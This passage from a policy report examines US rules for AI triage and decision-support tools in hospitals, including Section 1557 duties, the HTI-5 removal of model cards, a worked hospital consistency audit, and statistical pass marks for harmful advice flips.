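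An EU consistency test could also help patients elsewhere. Great Britain currently accepts many devices with EU certification. A company that had run the test for its notified body could also show the results to British and American hospitals at little extra cost.

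## What must hospitals check before they use a system?

US hospitals must look for the risk of discrimination in tools that support patient care, but no federal rule requires them to check whether a tool's advice is consistent. This gap matters most for software the FDA doesn't review, because the hospital is often the last organization that can block it. Hospitals will also get less information from vendors after a federal disclosure requirement ends on December 28, 2026.

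### The duty to look for discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. It applies to nearly every hospital, since nearly all accept Medicare or Medicaid. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210. The term includes anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to a language model, whether or not it is a medical device.

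The rule bars hospitals from using these tools to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also gives them an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to identify risky uses, according to the text in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. This duty applies to tools with "input variables or factors that measure" one of these characteristics, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*. Hospitals must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools they identify. Both duties took effect in May 2025.

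What is reasonable depends on the hospital. When HHS issued the rule, it explained that it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. A university hospital with its own data scientists would have to do more than a rural clinic.

The duties remain in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but left the rest of the section on decision support tools in place.

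Enforcement is likely to be weak. HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints and can ultimately cut off a hospital's federal funding. But a patient who is told to stay home can't know that the advice would have been different for someone of another race, so few patients will see a reason to complain. There appears to be no published enforcement action over a hospital's use of a language model.

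### Why "input variables" is a poor fit for language models

The rule's wording suits a formula, which lists its variables. A hospital could read the old kidney equation, see that it used race, and switch to the 2021 version. A language model has no such list, because it computes its answer from all the words in the message it receives and, often, in the patient's record.

The wording can be interpreted in two ways for a model that reads free text. Under the narrow interpretation, free text doesn't "measure" race or sex, so the hospital has nothing to identify. Hospitals then wouldn't have to examine the tools whose use of race is hardest to see. The broad interpretation includes any tool that reads free text, because almost every record gives the patient's age and sex. This protects patients better, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which tools to examine first. The ban on discrimination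 applies under both interpretations.

Deleting words such as "woman" or "Black" before the model reads the text may not solve the problem, because a name, a dialect or a prescription for estrogen can reveal the same information. Gourabathina and colleagues still found gaps between patients after removing all mention of gender. Deletion would also hide the patient's sex when it matters, as it does for sudden abdominal pain. Swapping the characteristic and comparing the advice is more informative, because it shows whether the model uses the characteristic and in which cases. The rule doesn't require this test, but the results would be good evidence of reasonable effort.

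The rule also leaves out much of the irrelevant information that can change a model's advice. A frightened tone, a low income and an expiring lease are not protected characteristics. Neither are typing errors, though they may be more common among people with limited English or a hand tremor. A patient could argue that a tool has a disparate impact, meaning that it looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others. Federal agencies have been less receptive to this argument since April 2025, when President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

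### What vendors had to disclose

Until now, hospitals could get some of the information they needed through a federal rule on health records software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programs. About 96% of hospitals had it in 2021 (ONC, Federal Register, 2025).

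ONC's Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability (HTI-1) rule took effect in stages from 2024 and applied to predictive tools that vendors supplied with certified software. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ONC defined these tools as technology that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output. A language model that recommends how soon a nurse should read a message would fit this definition.

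From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool, which ONC called source attributes. Many people call the full set a model card. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the attributes included the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, its training and test data, and whether it used demographic information or facts about patients' social circumstances. Others covered how well the tool performed and how fair it was to different groups, both in the developer's tests and in any tests on outside data. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks and describe how they would monitor it.

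The card's attributes did not include a flip rate, and vendors could mark some of the outside evidence as unavailable. But hospitals could use the card to find out whether a tool used race or sex, which Section 1557 requires them to do. Their AI committees could also compare the vendor's claims on the card with the tool's later performance.

### How HTI-5 removed the model card

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, to cut the cost of certification, originally by removing 34 of the 60 criteria. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the rule in a February 2026 letter, comparing the model card to a nutrition label. According to HealthLeaders (2026), he warned that removing the model card would make health systems' own governance of AI more important.

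The final rule, which ONC published on October 28, 2026, removed only 14 criteria. But it kept the plan to end both the source attributes and the risk management requirement, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The change takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's report to Congress on the rule.

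Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, the requirement discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole, not just the change to the cards, to save $1.55 billion.

The first reason is true, but it doesn't address the card's main purpose. Most commenters opposed removing the card, and some pointed out that its real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. The committee that chose the tool should have read about its training data, even though a nurse on a night shift doesn't need to.

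The third reason is even weaker. The FDA doesn't review exempt decision support tools, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard for many of them. That rule depends on hospitals knowing what information a tool uses, and HTI-5 removes the requirement that vendors tell them.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. A hospital that cares about consistency should also ask for:

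- the results of any consistency test, with the rewrites used;
- a test copy of the product, set up as it will be for patients;
- notice before the underlying model changes, with time to test the new version;
- permission to share test results with other hospitals.

A large hospital chain can probably get most of these terms, but a small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

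### State laws and voluntary guidance

A few states require or encourage clinicians to review what AI produces. In Texas, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must review the records the AI creates. Illinois prohibits therapists from using AI-generated treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them. California requires a disclaimer on AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed provider has read them, which gives hospitals a reason to have a provider check each draft. These reviews may catch plainly wrong advice, but not inconsistency between patients.

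The most detailed voluntary guidance comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. In September 2025, they published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which advises hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, protect patients' data, tell patients about its use when appropriate, train staff, assess risk and bias, monitor quality, and report safety problems confidentially.

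The guidance usefully advises hospitals buying software to ask whether the vendor tested it on patients like theirs, and to keep checking it after it goes into use. CHAI also publishes its own model card, which could replace some of what HTI-5 removes if enough hospitals insist on it. But a hospital can ignore the guidance without losing its accreditation, and the guidance doesn't explain how to run a consistency test or how many flips are too many.

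### How many hospitals test their tools?

Many hospitals already test predictive tools on their own patients, though more of them check accuracy than bias. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias, so only about 29% of all hospitals used such models and had checked them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those that belonged to a larger system were more likely to test.

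A federal analysis of the 2024 survey found higher rates of testing, roughly four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias, though the two analyses may not have counted testing in the same way. Both rely on hospitals' own reports and mostly concern older kinds of predictive model, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of returning to the hospital. Neither measured how many hospitals have ever reworded a message to see if the advice changes, but the number is probably very small.

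Local tests can find serious problems that a vendor's figures don't show. Hundreds of hospitals were already using a sepsis alert from Epic, the largest US vendor of hospital records software, when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The alert missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it went off for 18% of all hospital stays.

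### How a hospital could run its own audit

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to sort patients' messages into three queues: a call today, a call within three days, and routine. The hospital can test the model's consistency in about a month using messages that patients have already sent.

The hospital's own messages are better for this than invented ones because they contain the errors, worries and complaints that the tool will have to handle. Panda and colleagues, for example, describe their psychiatric test as a reusable audit framework, but 36% of their invented patients were non-binary, a larger share than in any hospital's population. The hospital also knows what happened after past messages, such as whether the patient with the sore calf had a clot. Privacy law generally allows a hospital to use patients' messages to check the quality of its care, but the messages should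 stay on systems that its privacy agreements cover.

A purely random sample would contain too few urgent messages. If 5% of messages are urgent, a random 400 would include only about 20, and these are the cases in which a flip can do the most harm. The hospital could instead choose 200 urgent messages and 200 others, then correct for this when it estimates the overall rate:

$$\text{overall rate}=0.05\times\text{rate in urgent messages}+0.95\times\text{rate in other messages}$$

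Suppose typing errors cause harmful flips in 8 of the 200 urgent messages (4%) and 1 of the 200 others (0.5%). The rate in the sample is 2.25%, but the estimated rate for all the hospital's messages is about 0.7%, because most of them are routine. The hospital should also report the 4%, because the overall rate understates the danger to patients with urgent messages.

Staff then make five new versions of each message: one with typing errors, one with an anxious tone, one with the patient's gender swapped, one with an irrelevant fact added, and one plain paraphrase for comparison. A clinician checks that each version still belongs in the same queue as the original and drops any that doesn't. Staff should also prepare about 50 messages in which a medical fact has changed, such as a message about calf pain that now mentions new shortness of breath, to check that the tool still reacts to information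 that matters.

Next, the hospital should run every version five times through the product as it has configured it, with its own instructions and its connection to patients' records. The test record has to change along with the message. If the message now describes a woman but the record still describes a man, the tool may react to the contradiction rather than to the patient's gender. The test copy must also be unable to send real replies or place real orders.

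A computer can detect when this tool's answer changes because every answer is one of three queues. Each patient gets only one answer, so the hospital should look for occasional dangerous answers as well as changes in the usual answer. A message that goes to "routine" in two runs out of five is a problem even if the usual answer is "a call today".

Two clinicians then judge each changed recommendation without knowing which version is the original, and a third settles any disagreement. They decide which queues would have been safe for that patient, without assuming the original answer was correct. They should also review about 50 cases in which the recommendation stayed the same, since the tool may have been consistently wrong.

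The hospital should repeat the audit after each update to the model and after any major change to its own instructions. It can reuse the same messages to compare results case by case, and add some new ones to keep the test current. Between audits, it should record how often staff overrule the tool. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians raised that to 84% on review, reversing more than half of the decisions not to approve. Records like these can't replace the audit, but they can show which kinds of message to test next.

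### What an audit costs, and who can't do one

There don't seem to be any published costs for such an audit, so the table gives a rough estimate. It assumes that an analyst costs $75 an hour and a clinician $150, and that 160 of the 2,000 rewrites change the recommendation.

| Task | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing messages, running the test and analyzing results | 80 analyst hours | $6,000 |
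| Checking the rewrites | 17 clinician hours, at 30 seconds each | $2,550 |
| Judging 160 changed recommendations | 16 clinician hours, at 3 minutes each for two people | $2,400 |
| Reviewing the 50 unchanged cases and 50 with a new medical fact | 10 clinician hours | $1,500 |
| Running the model | 12,250 answers at 5 cents each | About $600 |
| Total | | About $13,000 |

A repeat would be much cheaper because the rewrites already exist. With 16 hours of analyst time and 60 new changes to judge, it would cost about $2,700. These figures are for one tool and exclude meetings, legal advice and anything the vendor charges for a test copy. A hospital with 20 tools would spend about $260,000 before any updates. It should start with the tools that can delay urgent care.

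A large hospital can afford this, but many small rural ones have no analyst to run the test. They may also have too few urgent messages. If a rewrite causes a harmful flip in a share $h$ of cases, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ cases is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

If the true rate of harmful flips is 1%, an audit of 400 cases has a 98% chance of finding at least one, while an audit of 50 has only a 39% chance. A small hospital could therefore find none and wrongly conclude that the tool is safe.

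Small hospitals could pool their messages or rely on an audit by a larger hospital that uses the same product. Relying on another hospital's audit works only if both hospitals have set up the product in nearly the same way. The small hospital should at least run a few dozen of its own messages to check that the results look similar. If a vendor refuses to provide a test copy, no hospital can do the audit before launch, which is a good reason to choose another vendor.

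### Who should be responsible?

Hospitals and doctors don't think they should do most of this work. In comments on the FDA's discussion paper, provider groups argued that technology companies should answer for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also called for manufacturers to be held accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

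The provider groups are right that developers should test the core product. A developer can run one large consistency test for hundreds of hospitals and fix the problems it finds. It would be wasteful for each hospital to discover separately that the same model misreads misspelled messages.

But a developer can't test a setup it has never seen. A hospital may add its own instructions, connect the tool to its records, or use the tool's answers to decide how long a message waits. Making developers answer to the FDA also wouldn't help with exempt tools. The fairest approach is for developers to test the standard product and publish the results, and for hospitals to test whatever they change.

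A contract can require the developer to pay for testing or compensate the hospital for harm, but the hospital still has its duty under Section 1557, because the rule applies to the organization that receives federal money and uses the tool.

This division does not work when a hospital builds the tool itself, since it is then both developer and user. In *JAMA Health Forum*, Scott Gottlieb proposed a separate legal framework for academic medical centers in this position. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the idea.

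There is a good case for letting academic medical centers evaluate the tools they build. They have the records, analysts and clinicians to run a thorough audit, and they can correct a tool quickly when it fails. Requiring a full device application for every internal tool might discourage them from building useful ones. But a hospital that judges its own product has some of the same conflicts of interest as a company, so the rules should require outside reviewers and published test results.

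It would also need a rule for tools that other hospitals adopt. A message sorter that works well for one university hospital's patients may give worse advice at a rural hospital, where patients describe their symptoms differently and nobody has time to test it.

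## How could a pass mark for consistency be set?

A regulator could set a limit on how often irrelevant details lead to unsafe advice, and require enough test cases to show that a system stays under it. No regulator appears to have done this for medical advice, but the FDA has set numerical pass marks for glucose monitors and proposed some for pulse oximeters. The examples below mostly use the message sorter from the hospital audit, which has three queues (a call today, a call within three days, and routine). The limits suggested for it are illustrations, not official figures.

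### How the FDA tests glucose monitors and pulse oximeters

A continuous glucose monitor is a wearable sensor that measures blood sugar every few minutes. Some monitors send their readings straight to an insulin pump, so a wrong reading can lead to a dangerous dose. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) lists the special controls for these monitors, which the agency first applied to a Dexcom device in 2018. Several of them would suit a message sorter:

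| Rule for glucose monitors | Similar rule for a message sorter |
|---|---|
| Separate accuracy limits for low, middle and high readings | Separate limits for urgent and other messages |
| No reading below 70 when the true level is above 180, or the reverse | No urgent message in the routine queue because of an irrelevant detail |
| No more than 1% of readings show blood sugar rising when it is falling fast, or the reverse | A low limit on smaller errors, such as a call in three days instead of today |
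| Acceptable performance despite foods, supplements and drugs that could interfere | Acceptable performance despite typing errors, fear and stray facts |

The regulation also accounts for chance in the test results. When a monitor shows a low reading, the laboratory value must be within 15 milligrams per deciliter of it more than 85% of the time. The company has to meet this limit with the lower 95% confidence bound, which is roughly the lowest true rate that fits the results. If 88 of 100 low readings were close enough, the bound would be about 82% and the monitor would fail. With 880 of 1,000, the bound would be about 86% and it would pass.

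A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and some models are less accurate on dark skin. FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) would add a limit on how much the error can differ between skin-tone groups. It recommends an overall error below 3%. Between any two of three skin-tone groups, the average error should differ by less than 3.5 percentage points when oxygen is low and by less than 1.5 points when it is higher. A device should meet every limit with statistical confidence in a study of at least 150 people. The FDA had not finalized the draft by mid-2026, according to MedTech Dive.

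The result of such a test can depend heavily on its details. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) reports tests of 34 oximeters on groups of 24 people. Twenty-two devices met the FDA's 2013 accuracy limit, 21 met the criteria expected in a new international standard, and only one met those expected from the FDA. More devices passed when the groups were larger, and 18 could pass or fail depending on which people were included. A regulator therefore has to choose the limit and the sample size together.

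### Choosing the cases, rewrites and decision

The test cases should cover all the kinds of patients the tool is meant for, with additional urgent cases, as in the hospital audit. Three independent physicians should decide how long each patient could safely wait. If all three agree that a patient needs a call today, putting that patient in any later queue is an error, and the regulator can set a strict limit. If they disagree, two queues may both be defensible, and comparing the tool with other physicians is fairer.

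The glucose regulation's principle of testing "clinically relevant levels" of anything that might interfere would also be useful for the rewrites. Acetaminophen made some older sensors read too high, so a company should test a sensor at the levels found in people who take the drug. A regulator could likewise measure typing errors in real messages and set the test at the level of the worst tenth. This would reveal more than removing one comma and be fairer than getting every second letter wrong. The regulator should publish the kinds of rewrite in advance but keep the texts secret.

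The test should measure which queue the sorter puts each patient in, because that determines how long the patient waits. Blank replies and error messages should count as results too, so that a sorter can't improve its score by rejecting badly spelled messages. The FDA's draft guidance on oximeters similarly recommends keeping invalid and missing readings in the analysis.

A chatbot that asks follow-up questions also needs a measure of how quickly it tells patients to seek care. According to Innolitics, the FDA's proposed safety tests include how long a device takes to escalate as a case develops. If a chatbot tells a calm patient to seek care after two replies and a frantic patient after ten, the final advice is the same, but the frantic patient may have given up before receiving it.

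The tool should answer each version of a case once, as it would for a patient. When applying a limit on harmful changes in advice, the tester should include those caused by random variation between runs, because unsafe advice is just as dangerous when it occurs by chance.

### What should the tool be compared with?

In a discussion paper, the FDA suggests asking whether a device "performs as well as, or better than, a reference clinician", according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The agency also asks whether that clinician should be a generalist or a specialist. For a message sorter, the best comparison may be the nurses or family physicians who sort messages now.

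Another possibility is to compare the device with the care patients would otherwise get, which could mean a delayed review or none, as Wilson Sonsini explains. If messages now sit in a shared inbox for two days, even a somewhat inconsistent tool might get urgent patients seen sooner. This is a reasonable argument for a particular hospital but a poor national standard, because the worst-staffed hospitals would have the lowest pass mark.

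The tool's flip rate is hard to compare with physicians', because different physicians have to read the two versions of a message, and they would sometimes disagree even about the same version. It is simpler to give the tool and the physicians the same rewritten messages and compare how often each under-triages. The physicians in this comparison must not be the ones who set the right answers.

### Three forms of pass mark

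The simplest form is an absolute ceiling on harmful flips. Let $h$ be the share of urgent cases in which an irrelevant rewrite causes a harmful flip, and let $c$ be the ceiling. The tool passes if

$$\text{upper 95\% limit of } h<c$$

The calculation should include only cases in which the tool's original advice was safe. Otherwise, a tool that already under-triaged half the urgent patients could fail only on the other half, which would make its failure rate misleadingly low.

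A ceiling is easy to understand and doesn't excuse a tool for making the same mistakes as doctors. But somebody has to choose the number, and a ceiling that is too strict could keep out a tool that is safer than current care.

The second form, called non-inferiority, requires the tool to be no worse than physicians by more than a stated margin. If $\hat u_S$ and $\hat u_P$ are the shares of rewritten urgent messages that the system and the physicians under-triage in the test, and $m$ is the margin, the tool passes if

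$$(\hat u_S-\hat u_P)+1.645\,\text{SE}<m$$

SE is the standard error, which measures how much the difference typically varies from one sample to another. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the standard error is 0.8 points. If the tool under-triages 5.5% of the messages and physicians under-triage 5%, the result is about 1.8 points and the tool passes. If the tool under-triages 6%, the result is about 2.3 points and it fails, although the observed difference is only one point.

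A non-inferiority standard is based on how physicians perform in real care, but an inconsistent tool can still meet it. For example, a tool that under-triages 1% of the original messages and 5% of the rewritten ones is clearly sensitive to irrelevant details, yet it could still match physicians on the rewritten ones.

Regulators should also compare each new device with physicians, not with the last device cleared. If each device could be 2 points worse than the one before, under-triage could rise by 10 points over five devices without any of them failing.

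The third form limits the gap between groups of patients. For groups $A$ and $B$ and a largest acceptable gap $g$, the tool passes if

$$|\hat u_A-\hat u_B|+1.96\,\text{SE}<g$$

The AI has to pass for every pair of groups the regulator names. The multiplier is larger here because the gap could favor either group. The FDA's oximeter draft uses the same confidence level. The tester can swap gender or race within the same cases, but needs real patients' messages to test dialect or limited English.

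Under this criterion, the company has to show that any gap is small. A finding of "no significant difference" would be much weaker evidence, because a test with 50 cases would rarely find a significant difference even if a serious one existed. But a small gap doesn't show that the advice is good, since a tool that under-triages 20% of both men and women has no gap.

The best solution is probably to use all three. A ceiling would apply to clearly urgent cases, a non-inferiority requirement would apply to a broader set that includes borderline cases, and a gap limit would apply to groups that the tool might harm.

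### How many cases are enough?

A test can miss harmful flips by chance, as a small hospital's audit might. The chance of finding none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-h)^n$, where $h$ is the true rate. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-h)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad h\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication, provided the sample is larger than 30.

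To show that harmful flips occur in fewer than 1% of urgent cases, a company therefore needs about 300 cases without a single one. To show a rate below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. If the test does find harmful flips, the company needs more cases to support the same claim:

| Harmful flips found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 3,000 |
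| 1 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | About 6,300 |
| 4 | 913 | About 9,150 |

The smallest test is cheap, but it can easily fail a good tool. A tool with a true harmful-flip rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of producing at least one harmful flip in 299 cases, which would fail it. If the regulator used 913 cases and allowed up to four harmful flips, the same tool would pass more than 99% of the time. A tool with a true rate of 1% would have a 5% chance of passing either test. The company should choose its sample size before testing, because adding cases until the result looks good would make a lucky pass more likely.

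Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) warn in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* against treating 3 as a reasonable upper limit on the number of future events. A tool that passed a test of 300 cases with no harmful flips could still have a true harmful-flip rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, about a third of future batches of 300 cases would contain more than three harmful flips.

The cases also have to be independent. Sixty messages with five rewrites each produce 300 comparisons, but a tool that handles one version of a message safely will probably handle the others safely too. A strict solution is to count a message as failed if any of its five rewrites causes a harmful flip. The sample size is then 60, and if none fail, the test shows only that the failure rate per message is below about 5%.

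The other two forms of pass mark usually need more cases. The table assumes that the tool and physicians both under-triage 5% of urgent messages, that there is no true gap between groups, and that swapping a characteristic switches the advice between safe and unsafe in 4% of cases. The sample sizes for these two forms give such a tool an 80% chance of passing.

| Pass mark | Limit | Urgent cases needed |
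|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling | Harmful flips below 1% | 299, if none flips |
| Non-inferiority | Less than 2 points worse than physicians | About 1,470, with a physician also reading each one |
| Group gap, same cases with the characteristic swapped | Less than 2 points | About 1,050, each in two versions |
| Group gap, different patients | Less than 2 points | About 2,500 in each group |

Widening the non-inferiority margin from 2 points to 5 would cut the number of cases needed from about 1,470 to 235, while narrowing it to 1 point would raise the number to almost 5,900. Many physicians should share the reading, because if only three or four did it, the result could depend mostly on how cautious they were.

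### What a margin means for patients

A margin of 2 percentage points sounds small, so a regulator should translate it into people. Suppose that patients send a hospital system 100,000 messages a year and 10,000 of them are urgent. These are invented round numbers. If irrelevant details added 2 points of under-triage, then

$$10{,}000\times 0.02=200$$

so 200 more people a year would wait too long. That assumes every urgent message contains such details. If only three in ten did, the number would be 60. Not all of those patients would come to harm, since some would call again or go to an emergency department anyway, but a few might have a clot or a heart attack.

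The regulator could also start with the number of delayed patients it would accept and calculate the ceiling from that. If it decided that irrelevant details should delay fewer than 20 of the 10,000 urgent patients, the ceiling would be 0.2%, and a company would need about 1,500 test cases without a failure to show that its tool met it. A regulator has reason to be stricter than any one hospital, because if 100 hospital systems of this size used the same tool, a 2-point ceiling would allow up to 20,000 delayed patients.

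Over-triage needs its own margin, because most messages aren't urgent. A two-percentage-point rise in over-triage among the 90,000 non-urgent messages would mean 1,800 unnecessary same-day calls. At ten minutes each, they would take 300 hours of staff time, and some urgent patients would wait longer. But one unnecessary call does far less harm than one missed clot, so the regulator could reasonably allow more over-triage than under-triage.

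### Why consistency alone is a bad target

A tool that always gives the same answer never flips, whether it sends everyone home or to the emergency department. The following table applies this to the 100,000 messages:

| Tool | Flips | Urgent messages under-triaged | Other messages over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "emergency department" | 0 | 0 of 10,000 | 90,000 of 90,000 |
| Always "routine" | 0 | 10,000 of 10,000 | 0 of 90,000 |
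| An imaginary useful tool | Some | 300 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 90,000 |

A ranking based only on the number of flips puts the useful tool last. Counting only harmful flips doesn't solve the problem, because the "routine" tool never gives urgent patients safe advice that could flip to unsafe advice.

Real models can have a milder form of this problem, as MedGemma did in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Because ordinary accuracy can hide it when one answer is much more common than the other, Gourabathina and colleagues also calculated balanced accuracy:

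$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct "yes" answers}}{\text{cases where "yes" is right}}+\frac{\text{correct "no" answers}}{\text{cases where "no" is right}}\right)$$

A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%. On the original cases, MedGemma scored 66%, compared with 89% for physicians and 90% for GPT-4o. Llama-3.3-70B was nearly as accurate as physicians by the ordinary measure, but its balanced accuracy was only about 71%.

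Separate limits on under-triage and over-triage make a better pass mark than balanced accuracy, because an average lets a good score on one make up for a bad score on the other. The regulator might allow the message sorter to under-triage at most 5% of urgent messages and over-triage at most 10% of the rest. These limits should apply to both the original and the rewritten messages. The tool should also have to change its advice in response to a relevant change, such as new shortness of breath in the man with the swollen calf.

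### How a test could mislead

A model that has seen public test cases in training may look too sensitive to the rewrites, as explained earlier. If it has also memorized the rewrites, it will look more consistent than it is. Some of the cases in *Sense and Sensitivity* come from Reddit and a public collection of exam questions, so developers may already have trained models on them.

Innolitics reports that the FDA also worries about public tests becoming saturated, meaning that nearly every system scores so well that the test no longer separates good systems from bad ones. An outside organization could avoid both problems by keeping the cases secret and replacing some of them every year. Wilson Sonsini points to two FDA programs as possible models, one for accrediting testing laboratories and one for approving tools companies use to evaluate devices. The organization could also test tools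 on a set of public cases for comparison. If a tool does much better on those than on equally difficult secret cases, its developer probably trained it on the public ones.

A company that can keep retaking the test may pass by luck, even if the cases are secret. A tool with a true harmful flip rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without a harmful flip. With ten attempts on fresh cases, the chance of passing at least once is 40%. The regulator should therefore require companies to register every attempt and explain what they changed after a failure.

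Rewrites made by a language model can also mislead. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and was also one of the models tested, and it may handle its own style of writing unusually well. The researchers gave it a sample rewrite to imitate, in which "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze", a sentence few patients would write. A regulator could pay people to describe the same symptoms in their own words while hurried or upset, then check whether their versions cause about as many flips as the model's. If they cause more, the model's rewrites are too easy a test.

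If a language model marks the free-text replies, its errors can also change whether a tool passes. Innolitics once proposed that people check such a marker, with a required acceptance rate above 95%. That may be enough to measure average quality, but a marker that gets 5% of replies wrong would make about 15 mistakes in 300, and a single harmful flip could fail a tool. Clinicians should therefore check every harmful flip the marker reports and a sample of the replies it marks as safe.

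A tool can have a low overall error rate and still give one group much worse advice. Suppose a test has 2,000 urgent messages, including 100 from people with limited English. The tool makes harmful flips in 6 of these 100 messages and in 4 of the other 1,900. Its overall rate is 0.5%, with an upper limit of about 0.85%, so it passes a ceiling of 1%. But the rate for people with limited English is 6%. To address this problem, the FDA's oximeter draft recommends that each of the three skin-tone groups make up at least a quarter of the participants. A regulator could set similar minimum numbers for patients with limited English and for dangerous conditions such as clots.

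The effect of a rewrite can also vary with the source of the messages. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, a colorful tone lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 14.4 points on the forum posts and by 19.6 points on the messages from cancer patients. A hospital that treats cancer needs the second figure, because an average of the two would understate its risk.

Checking every group and every rewrite separately creates the opposite problem, because some results will look bad by chance. *Sense and Sensitivity* had four kinds of rewrite and three decisions, so 12 comparisons for each model. If the comparisons were independent, a regulator that failed tools for any statistically significant change would fail a tool with no real sensitivity 46% of the time. If the regulator instead required proof of consistency on all 12, a good tool with an 80% chance of passing each one would pass them all only 7% of the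 time.

The FDA's oximeter draft limits the problem by naming three main criteria in advance and requiring a device to meet all of them. A regulator could do the same for the message sorter, with a limit on harmful flips, a comparison with physicians and a limit on the largest gap between groups. It could use the remaining comparisons to choose what to examine in a second test with new cases.

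## When should a failed consistency test block deployment?

A failed consistency test should block a system that acts alone or advises patients about urgent problems until the maker fixes the fault or removes the affected use. If a clinician can check the output against what they already know about the patient, a restriction or a warning may be enough.

People disagree about when a failed consistency test should block deployment. According to RAPS, the FDA received widely varying advice in more than 500 comments on its August 2026 discussion paper. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and medical technology companies. Some people want proof of robustness before any clinical use, and some would require more proof for riskier tools. Others would release tools sooner and monitor them, or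 would compare them with the care that patients get now.

To compare these views, suppose a company tests its tool on 600 high-stakes cases and changes one irrelevant detail in each. The pass mark is a harmful flip rate below 1%. The tool makes 12 harmful flips (2%), with an upper 95% limit of about 3.2%, so it fails. It is as accurate as physicians on the original cases.

### Proof before any clinical use

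Gourabathina and colleagues, an MIT-led team, conclude in *Sense and Sensitivity* that "robustness to realistic variations is an essential evaluation criterion for clinical LLMs". They also say it is critical to study such variation before deployment. Their results support a ban on tools that fail consistency tests, though they don't propose one.

Those results showed that a company can't infer robustness from accuracy on the original cases. Once the tool is in use, a frightened patient has no way to know that a calmer message would have gotten better advice.

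The main objection, which the FDA also raises in its paper, is that no test can cover everything patients might write. In *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, the neuroscientist and autism advocate Ruttenberg (2026) complains that the agency's paper never mentions neurodivergent users. An autistic patient may describe pain in a way unlike any of the test's rewrites, so a tool could pass the test and still give that patient bad advice.

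Twelve harmful flips in a test of a few hundred cases are enough to show that a tool is unsafe for some people. A pass on the same test is weaker evidence, because so few cases can't prove that the tool is safe for everybody.

A harder objection to answer is that a harmful flip in a test does not necessarily harm a patient. If a nurse would have corrected ten of the 12 flips, a ban might do patients more harm than good. How much a failure matters therefore depends on who acts on the advice.

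### More proof for riskier tools

The American Medical Association has called for "risk-based oversight" of generative AI in medicine. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, told the FDA that "regulatory expectations should scale proportionately with a device's risk profile". The Chamber drew on feedback from device makers, health systems and developers of foundation models, so its comment gives some idea of what they want.

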